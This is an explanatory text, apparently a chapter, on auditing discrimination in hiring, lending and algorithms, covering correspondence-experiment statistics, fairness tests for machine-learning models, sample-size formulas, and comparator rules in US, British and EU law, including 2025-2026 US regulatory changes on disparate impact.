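An employer that ignores race and calls two of the four applicants will call both Black applicants one time in six, because only one of the six possible pairs is all Black. Only five employers called that pair, so at most about 30 of the 60 ignore race. About five of those 30 would call both White applicants, so at least 25 of the 30 employers in the first row, or 83 per cent, are discriminating.

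Using a more powerful version of this argument, Kline and Walters estimated that employers discriminated against Black applicants for at least 17 per cent of the jobs in a 2015 US experiment. Among jobs where the employer called both White applicants and neither Black one, the estimate was at least 85 per cent. In a Mexico City experiment with eight applications per job, the estimates were at least 19 per cent of jobs for discrimination against men and at least 9 per cent for discrimination against women, although the average gap favoured women by only about 3 percentage points.

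The 85 per cent figure is less certain than "at least" suggests. Kline and Walters also fitted a simpler model to the same data, in which each employer either ignores race or penalises Black applicants by a fixed amount. Under that model, the chance was 62 per cent, or 79 per cent if the two White applicants had the weaker résumés. A regulator who wanted to be 80 per cent sure before investigating would act on the 85 per cent figure but not on the other two.

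Under the simpler model, a regulator that sent four applications per job and used a conventional test at the 1 per cent level would make mostly false accusations. With the same number of applications, a rule requiring 80 per cent certainty would hardly ever lead to an investigation. With ten applications per job, that rule would catch about 7.5 per cent of the discriminating employers and wrongly investigate fewer than 0.2 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 employers, of whom 170 discriminate, the regulator would correctly investigate about 13, wrongly investigate at most 2, and miss more than 150 that discriminate.

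Sending five strong applications from Black candidates and five weak ones from White candidates would raise the share caught to about 10 per cent. Sending more applications would also help, but only up to a point, because the method assumes that an employer treats each application independently. Kline and Walters found no evidence against this assumption with eight applications, but they expect it to fail if one job receives very many.

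### Grades in place of a league table

The later experiment on large US companies by Kline, Rose and Walters, which was the model for Gao and colleagues' hiring test, produced far more evidence on each employer. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) names and grades 97 of the companies, each of which received up to 1,000 applications. Even with that many applications, the estimate for each company is noisy. If a company replied to a quarter of its applicants, the standard error of its racial gap would be about 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than the average gap in the whole experiment. Ranking the companies from 1 to 97 would therefore put some near the bottom mainly through bad luck.

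Kline and colleagues ask whether the evidence on each pair of companies is strong enough to call one worse than the other, rather than ranking every company. A correct ordering scores a quarter of a point, a wrong one scores minus one, and a tie scores zero. At an 80 per cent chance of being right, the expected gain of 0.25 × 0.8 equals the expected loss of 1 × 0.2, so ordering two companies is worthwhile only above 80 per cent. A computer then looks for the set of grades with the highest expected score across all pairs, because the separate verdicts have to fit into one consistent order.

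| | Each company alone | Using its industry too |
|---|---|---|
| Grades for race | 3 | 4 |
| Pairs of companies in the wrong order | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Correlation with the true order | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Companies with the worst grade | 2 | 9 |
| Average gap in contact rates, worst grade | 24% | 23% |

The correlation is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the first column, about 25 per cent of pairs must therefore be in the right order, and about 71 per cent are tied. Few pairs are in the wrong order, largely because the grades don't rank most companies against each other.

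For the second column, the method shrinks each company's estimate towards the average for its industry instead of the average for everyone, because industry explains more than half of the variation between companies. This makes the grades much more informative, but a company in a bad industry may get a worse grade than its own record would have earned, and it could reasonably object to being named for what its competitors do. These industry-based grades are more useful to a regulator deciding where to look first, but grades based on a company's own applications seem fairer for a public accusation against it.

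Under the same method, most companies showed a negligible gender preference, and those that avoided male applicants were concentrated in clothing.

### Tests designed for a search

Computer scientists have built tests that deliberately search for the worst treatment and account for that search in the result. In *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021), the auditor starts with a sample of real people whose true outcomes are known. The *loss* measures how wrong the model is about each person. Software changes each person's record in small steps that increase the loss, with a penalty for moving away from the original. The penalty uses a measure of similarity that ignores or discounts differences linked to the protected attribute, so the search can change those features with little or no penalty but can't turn a good borrower into a bad one.

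The auditor divides each person's loss after the search by the loss before it. The search always raises the loss, so this ratio exceeds 1 even for a good model, and a ratio above 1 is no evidence of unfairness. The test instead asks whether the average ratio exceeds a tolerance such as 1.25, which Maity and colleagues derive from the "four-fifths" guideline in US employment rules. If *S* is the average ratio among *n* people and *v* is its standard deviation, the model fails when

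*S* − 1.645 × *v* / √*n* > 1.25.

If the average is 1.40 and the standard deviation is 1.2, the left side is 1.30 for 400 people, so the model fails, but 1.20 for 100 people, so it passes. The false-alarm rate stays near 5 per cent because the software runs the same fixed search for everyone and the auditor averages all the results instead of keeping only the worst. The search may stop before it finds the worst case, so a model that passes could still be unfair.

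*Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) describes a related test that needs only the model's outputs. The auditor calculates how much the average loss can rise if weight shifts from some people in the sample to similar people with the same true outcome, up to a fixed total distance. If the model treats similar people alike, the loss can't rise much.

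Researchers usually estimate the margin of error on such a figure with the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples of the same size from the data and recalculates the figure each time. Xue and colleagues show that this can fail here because the figure is the maximum over many possible shifts. A small change in the data can change which shift gives the maximum, so the errors need not follow a normal curve. One of their remedies is to draw smaller samples. They applied the test to COMPAS and reported racial and gender bias. This is stronger evidence than a few photographs because the calculation accounts for the search over shifts, but it depends on a measure of similarity learned from data, which a critic could reject.

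### How many cases are enough?

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by calculating beforehand how much data the audit needs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for comparing two groups. To detect a gap *g* when the auditor will tolerate a gap of *t*, the total number of people is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*v*₁ / *h* + *v*₂ / (1 − *h*)] / (*g* − *t*)².

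Here *h* is the share of the sample taken from the first group, and each group's *v* is its refusal rate multiplied by its approval rate. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap.

If the auditor expects the bank to refuse 20 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, *v* is 0.16 for men and 0.21 for women. With equal numbers of each and no tolerance, *n* is 7.85 × 0.74 / 0.01, or about 580 people. Tolerating 5 points halves the difference to be detected, which quadruples the sample to about 2,320. Singh and colleagues recommend taking more people from the group whose results vary more, but that would reduce the sample of 580 by only two or three people.

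Close matching can reduce the number. If *D* is the share of pairs that are discordant, the standard formula for paired data gives the number of pairs as

[1.96 × √*D* + 0.84 × √(*D* − *g*²)]² / *g*².

If the two decisions in each pair are unrelated, 38 per cent of pairs at this bank will be discordant, and the auditor will need about 296 pairs, almost the same sample size as for two separate groups. If matching on the right features lowers the discordant share to 20 per cent, about 155 pairs are enough.

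These figures are for one test of the whole bank. An auditor who tests 1,000 people separately, and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of even one false alarm, must test each one at the 0.005 per cent level. That raises *z*₁ to 4.06 and the number of people needed from 580 to about 1,775 for every complainant. No ordinary bank has that many close matches for each customer. With 16 neighbours on each side, as in Anna's first test, even a single two-sided test at the 5 per cent level would reliably detect only gaps of about 44 points or more. The requirement is manageable for a language model, because the auditor can run one person's application 1,775 times.

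## What can a matched pair prove in law?

Anna will never find the hundreds of close matches a statistician would like, but she may not need them in court. A civil court decides whether discrimination is more likely than not, and one good comparator can be enough to make the bank explain its decision. If Peter had the same finances and got the loan, a judge may presume that Anna's sex made the difference unless the bank gives a legitimate reason, such as her recent change of job. A single pair is still weak statistical evidence, but the court expects the bank to explain because only the bank knows why it refused her.

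### Three steps in American courts

The usual US framework comes from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. Percy Green, a Black mechanic whom the aircraft maker had laid off, joined a protest that blocked roads to its factory. When he later applied for an advertised job, the company turned him down because of the protest. The Court set out three steps:

1. The complainant shows that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified and was rejected, and that the employer went on looking for people with his qualifications.
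2. The employer gives a lawful reason.
3. The complainant tries to show that the reason is a pretext.

Comparators matter most at the third step. The Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something as serious as Green had. At the second step, the employer only has to offer evidence of a reason for its decision, not prove that it was the real one. The burden of persuading the court stays with the complainant throughout. Jurors who disbelieve the employer may find discrimination but don't have to.

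Courts disagree about how alike a comparator must be, and some have required "nearly identical" circumstances. In *Lewis v. Union City* (2019), a federal appeals court in Atlanta rejected that wording and required similarity "in all material respects". A Georgia police department had dismissed Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective whose doctor advised against the Taser and pepper-spray training it required. She pointed to two white men who had failed fitness tests and been given 90 days to fix the problem. The court rejected them as comparators, partly because their problem could be fixed and partly because the department had dealt with them under different policies. As with exact matching, a stricter test leaves fewer people with a a valid comparator.

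In lending, a plaintiff may need a comparator from the start. An employer raises suspicion by rejecting a qualified applicant and continuing to look, but a bank doesn't by refusing one loan and granting others, because borrowers don't compete for one vacancy. The federal appeals court in Chicago therefore declined to apply the first step unchanged to credit in *Latimore v. Citibank* (1998). Other appeals courts have used it in credit cases.

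### Complainants from the majority

Some courts used to require more evidence from white, male or heterosexual plaintiffs. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, worked for Ohio's youth-prison agency. The agency gave a promotion Ames wanted to a lesbian woman, then demoted Ames and gave her old job to a gay man. The lower court required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency was the unusual employer that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this extra requirement because the employment statute protects any individual. It didn't decide whether the agency had discriminated against Ames.

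*Ames* gives auditors a legal reason, besides the statistical one, to search for pairs in which either group was treated worse. If a bank refuses a White applicant and approves a similar Black applicant, the White applicant probably now has to meet the same initial standard in court as a Black applicant would in the reverse case. The credit statute also protects "any applicant". Two justices went further and questioned whether courts should keep using the *McDonnell Douglas* steps at all.

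### Britain and the European Union

Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably, because of a protected characteristic, than one treats "or would treat" others. The circumstances of the two cases must not differ materially. The words "or would treat" allow a hypothetical comparator, so Anna could win her claim without pointing to Peter if other evidence showed how the bank would have treated a man in her position.

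A real comparator whose circumstances differ from the claimant's can still help a court decide how a hypothetical one would have been treated. In *Shamoon* (2003), a female chief inspector in Northern Ireland's police was stopped from appraising junior officers after complaints about how she did it. Two male chief inspectors continued to do appraisals, but nobody had complained about them, so the House of Lords held that they weren't true comparators. The judges accepted that the treatment of such people can still be evidence of how a man with complaints against him would have been treated.

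EU directives use a similar test. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, the question is whether one person is treated less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation".

| | US employment law | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| How alike? | Varies by court, from "all material respects" to "nearly identical" | No material difference | Comparable situation |
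| Hypothetical comparator? | Complainants usually cite real people or other evidence of motive | Yes | Yes |
| After an initial case | Employer must give a reason | Employer must prove it didn't discriminate | Employer must prove it didn't discriminate |

The last row favours complainants in Europe, but only once they have presented enough evidence to shift the burden of proof. In *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007), the English Court of Appeal held that a difference in sex and a difference in treatment show only that discrimination is possible, and that a tribunal needs something more before the employer has to disprove it. Audit evidence supports this requirement, because placebo pairs, which share the protected attribute, are often treated differently too.

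The other side also usually holds the facts about a comparator. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, was rejected twice by a German company that wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to the information, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as part of her evidence.

### Evidence from testers

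In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a tester who is lied to about available housing can sue, even if she never meant to rent. Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, asked about flats near Richmond, Virginia, and was told there were none, while a white tester was told there were some. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, so the lie itself harmed Coleman. The white tester had been told the truth and couldn't sue on that ground.

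The fair-housing group that sent the testers could sue too, if the landlord's conduct had damaged its counselling work. In 2024 the Court read that part of *Havens* narrowly, calling the case unusual and holding that organisations can't gain the right to sue merely by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

Courts have reached different results on whether job testers can sue. An appeals court in Washington, D.C., did not let some testers sue in 1994 under an older version of the employment statute, but the one in Chicago let two sue under the current version in 2000. Testers' evidence can still be valuable when they cannot sue, because a real applicant can bring the case and call them as witnesses.

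Since 2006, France has gone further than most countries by treating discrimination as a criminal offence even if the victim asked for the job or service only to expose it. The EU's Court of Justice, however, held in *Kratzer* (2016) that the employment directives don't protect people who apply for jobs only to claim compensation.

### How bank examiners choose files

Under the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009), examiners compare real applicants' files instead of sending letters from invented customers. In this *comparative file review*, they set refused applicants from a protected group beside approved applicants from outside it. Suppose a bank refused 120 Black applicants and approved 400 White ones. The examiners would read 51 to 100 of the refused files and 100 to 300 of the approved ones, with no more than five approved files for each refused file they read. They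 read more if the bank seems riskier, and they choose the files by judgment, not at random.

They concentrate on *marginal* cases, in which the applicant was neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. A refusal is marginal if, for example, the applicant nearly met the requirement that the bank cited, or the bank decided faster than the reason it cited would normally allow. The two files needn't match on everything. *Side by Side*, a guide for lenders that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had online in 1999, recommends looking for similar flaws. If the bank refused a Black applicant for having too much debt, the useful comparison is with a White applicant who had as much debt and got the loan.

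This is an efficient way to find suspicious pairs, but because it starts from minority refusals, it misses pairs in which the bank refused only the White applicant. Under the procedures, examiners consider such cases later, if the bank replies that its inconsistencies are random. They should find no violation if the bank can document that similar minority applicants got the favourable treatment about as often. The count of these reverse cases therefore comes from the bank instead of from a sample that the examiners drew.

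Examiners test most other excuses for consistency. If a bank says it approved a White applicant because he was an existing customer, it should be able to show that being a customer also helped minority applicants. Examiners should be sceptical of a "gut feeling", and shouldn't accept "close call" as an explanation when two identical applicants got different answers. Some excuses are easier to make. A bank may cite an unusual lending standard without showing that it applied the standard to anyone else, provided the standard is prudent and nothing in the files contradicts it. It may also lend to an unqualified applicant because an important customer referred him. If its important customers are nearly all White, that practice will favour White applicants without breaking the rule.

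The procedures mainly test how people use credit scores. Suppose the pass mark is 660, and a loan officer approves a White applicant with 640 because of a long record with the bank. Examiners then look for minority applicants whom the bank refused despite scores of 640 or more, and check whether any had a similar record. This can catch an officer who makes exceptions for only some applicants, but it can't show whether the score itself is fair. The appendix to the procedures has one sentence on that question, which tells examiners to consult their agency's staff.

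Regulators still use the method. The FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025) repeats questions from the 2009 appendix almost word for word. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) has kept its handbook, *Fair Lending* (2023), but has struck out the passages on disparate impact.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Those deletions followed President Trump's executive order of April 23, 2025, which set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. The order can't repeal a statute, but it can change what agencies enforce. In its July 14, 2025 bulletin *Fair Lending*, the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The FDIC removed the subject from its manual in August and the credit-union regulator followed in September, according to a 2026 letter from members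 of the Senate Banking Committee.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on April 22, 2026, gives the CFPB's reasoning. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes. The CFPB contrasts this with the Fair Housing Act, which also forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. The Supreme Court has read those words as referring to effects. The CFPB concludes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only disparate treatment.

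Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change. Opponents cited a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. Two federal appeals courts had also found that the Act covers disparate impact, though the CFPB replies that neither analysed the text. The CFPB's argument is stronger on the Act's wording but weaker on what Congress expected. Since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the question is open.

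The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers words and images that show an intention to discriminate, whereas the official commentary used to refer to "acts or practices". This could matter to mortgage testers because their evidence is often that a loan officer coached one of them less or never called back.

In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims in any context. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* keeps disparate-treatment claims under the credit statute and doesn't override state law. It also cites a June 9, 2026 Justice Department opinion that the government can't constitutionally push employers into decisions motivated by race.

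One of the FTC's complaints also applies to matched pairs. Outside mortgages, US lenders generally may not ask an applicant's race, so analysts often estimate it from surname and address. If one person in ten in each estimated group belongs to the other, a true gap of 20 points will appear as 16. In a single pair, the complainant estimated to be Black and the comparator estimated to be White may be the same race.

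Two lawsuits had challenged the Regulation B change by the end of October. The National Fair Housing Alliance brought the first, which WRE News reported on May 28 in *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB Over Changes to Equal Credit Opportunity* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

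Other US laws still recognize disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, Congress wrote it into the main employment statute in 1991, and some states have their own versions. The claims available to a loan applicant can therefore depend on what the loan is for. Anna wanted a car, so she would have to argue over the credit statute. If she had wanted to repair her home, as Tom did, she could also have used the Fair Housing Act.

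### More weight on individuals

Where the law prohibits only disparate treatment, comparisons between individuals become the main evidence, because lenders seldom put a discriminatory reason in writing. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025) counts an unexplained difference in how a lender handles similar applicants as possible disparate treatment, even without proof of prejudice.

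Matched pairs suit cases such as a loan officer who makes exceptions to the rules or a model that takes sex as an input. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court said the test for causation is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", which fairly describes an attribute swap.

Matched pairs are poor evidence of discrimination through a proxy such as postcode. A model that refuses everyone from a city's northern postcodes passes every test that changes only the applicant's race. A Black applicant from the north could point to a White applicant from the south who was approved, but the bank would reply that their postcodes differ.

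Under the old regulation, evidence of the rule's effect could raise the question of whether the rule met a legitimate business need that a less harmful rule couldn't meet as well. Under the new one, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected attribute. Matched pairs provide little evidence of that intention. The evidence would have to come from the model's history: who proposed the postcode rule, what they knew about the city, and which alternatives they rejected.

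Commenters warned the CFPB about this and argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a lender uses AI. The CFPB answered that intentional proxies remain illegal, that liability for effects could discourage models that widen access to credit, and that, in any case, Congress chose the limit. The first answer doesn't address proxies that a model finds without anyone intending it to.

British law is stricter about perfect proxies. In 1990 the House of Lords decided the case of Mr James, who had to pay to enter a council swimming pool while his wife got in free. Both were 61. The council gave free entry to everyone of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The judges held that this was direct discrimination, even if the motive was kind, because pension age depended on sex. A postcode rarely matches race so exactly, so a claim about one would usually be for indirect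 discrimination, which British and EU law still recognise.

### Pairs against an algorithm

The best-known US lawsuit over hiring software relies on the software's effects on groups rather than on matched pairs. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claim go ahead. Massachusetts also relied on group effects in its $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in 2025. The state said Earnest's model hurt Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. Two applicants who differed only in race would have had the same default rate in the model, because they would have attended the same college.

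A Finnish case came much closer to a matched pair. In 2018 the country's discrimination tribunal considered the case of a man whom a credit company had refused credit for an online purchase. The company had scored him on statistics about people of his age, sex, language and place of residence, without looking at his income. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. The comparator was hypothetical, but the company's own scoring table showed that a woman or a Swedish speaker whose other details matched his would have got the credit. The tribunal found direct discrimination and banned the practice, with a €100,000 fine if the company continued it.
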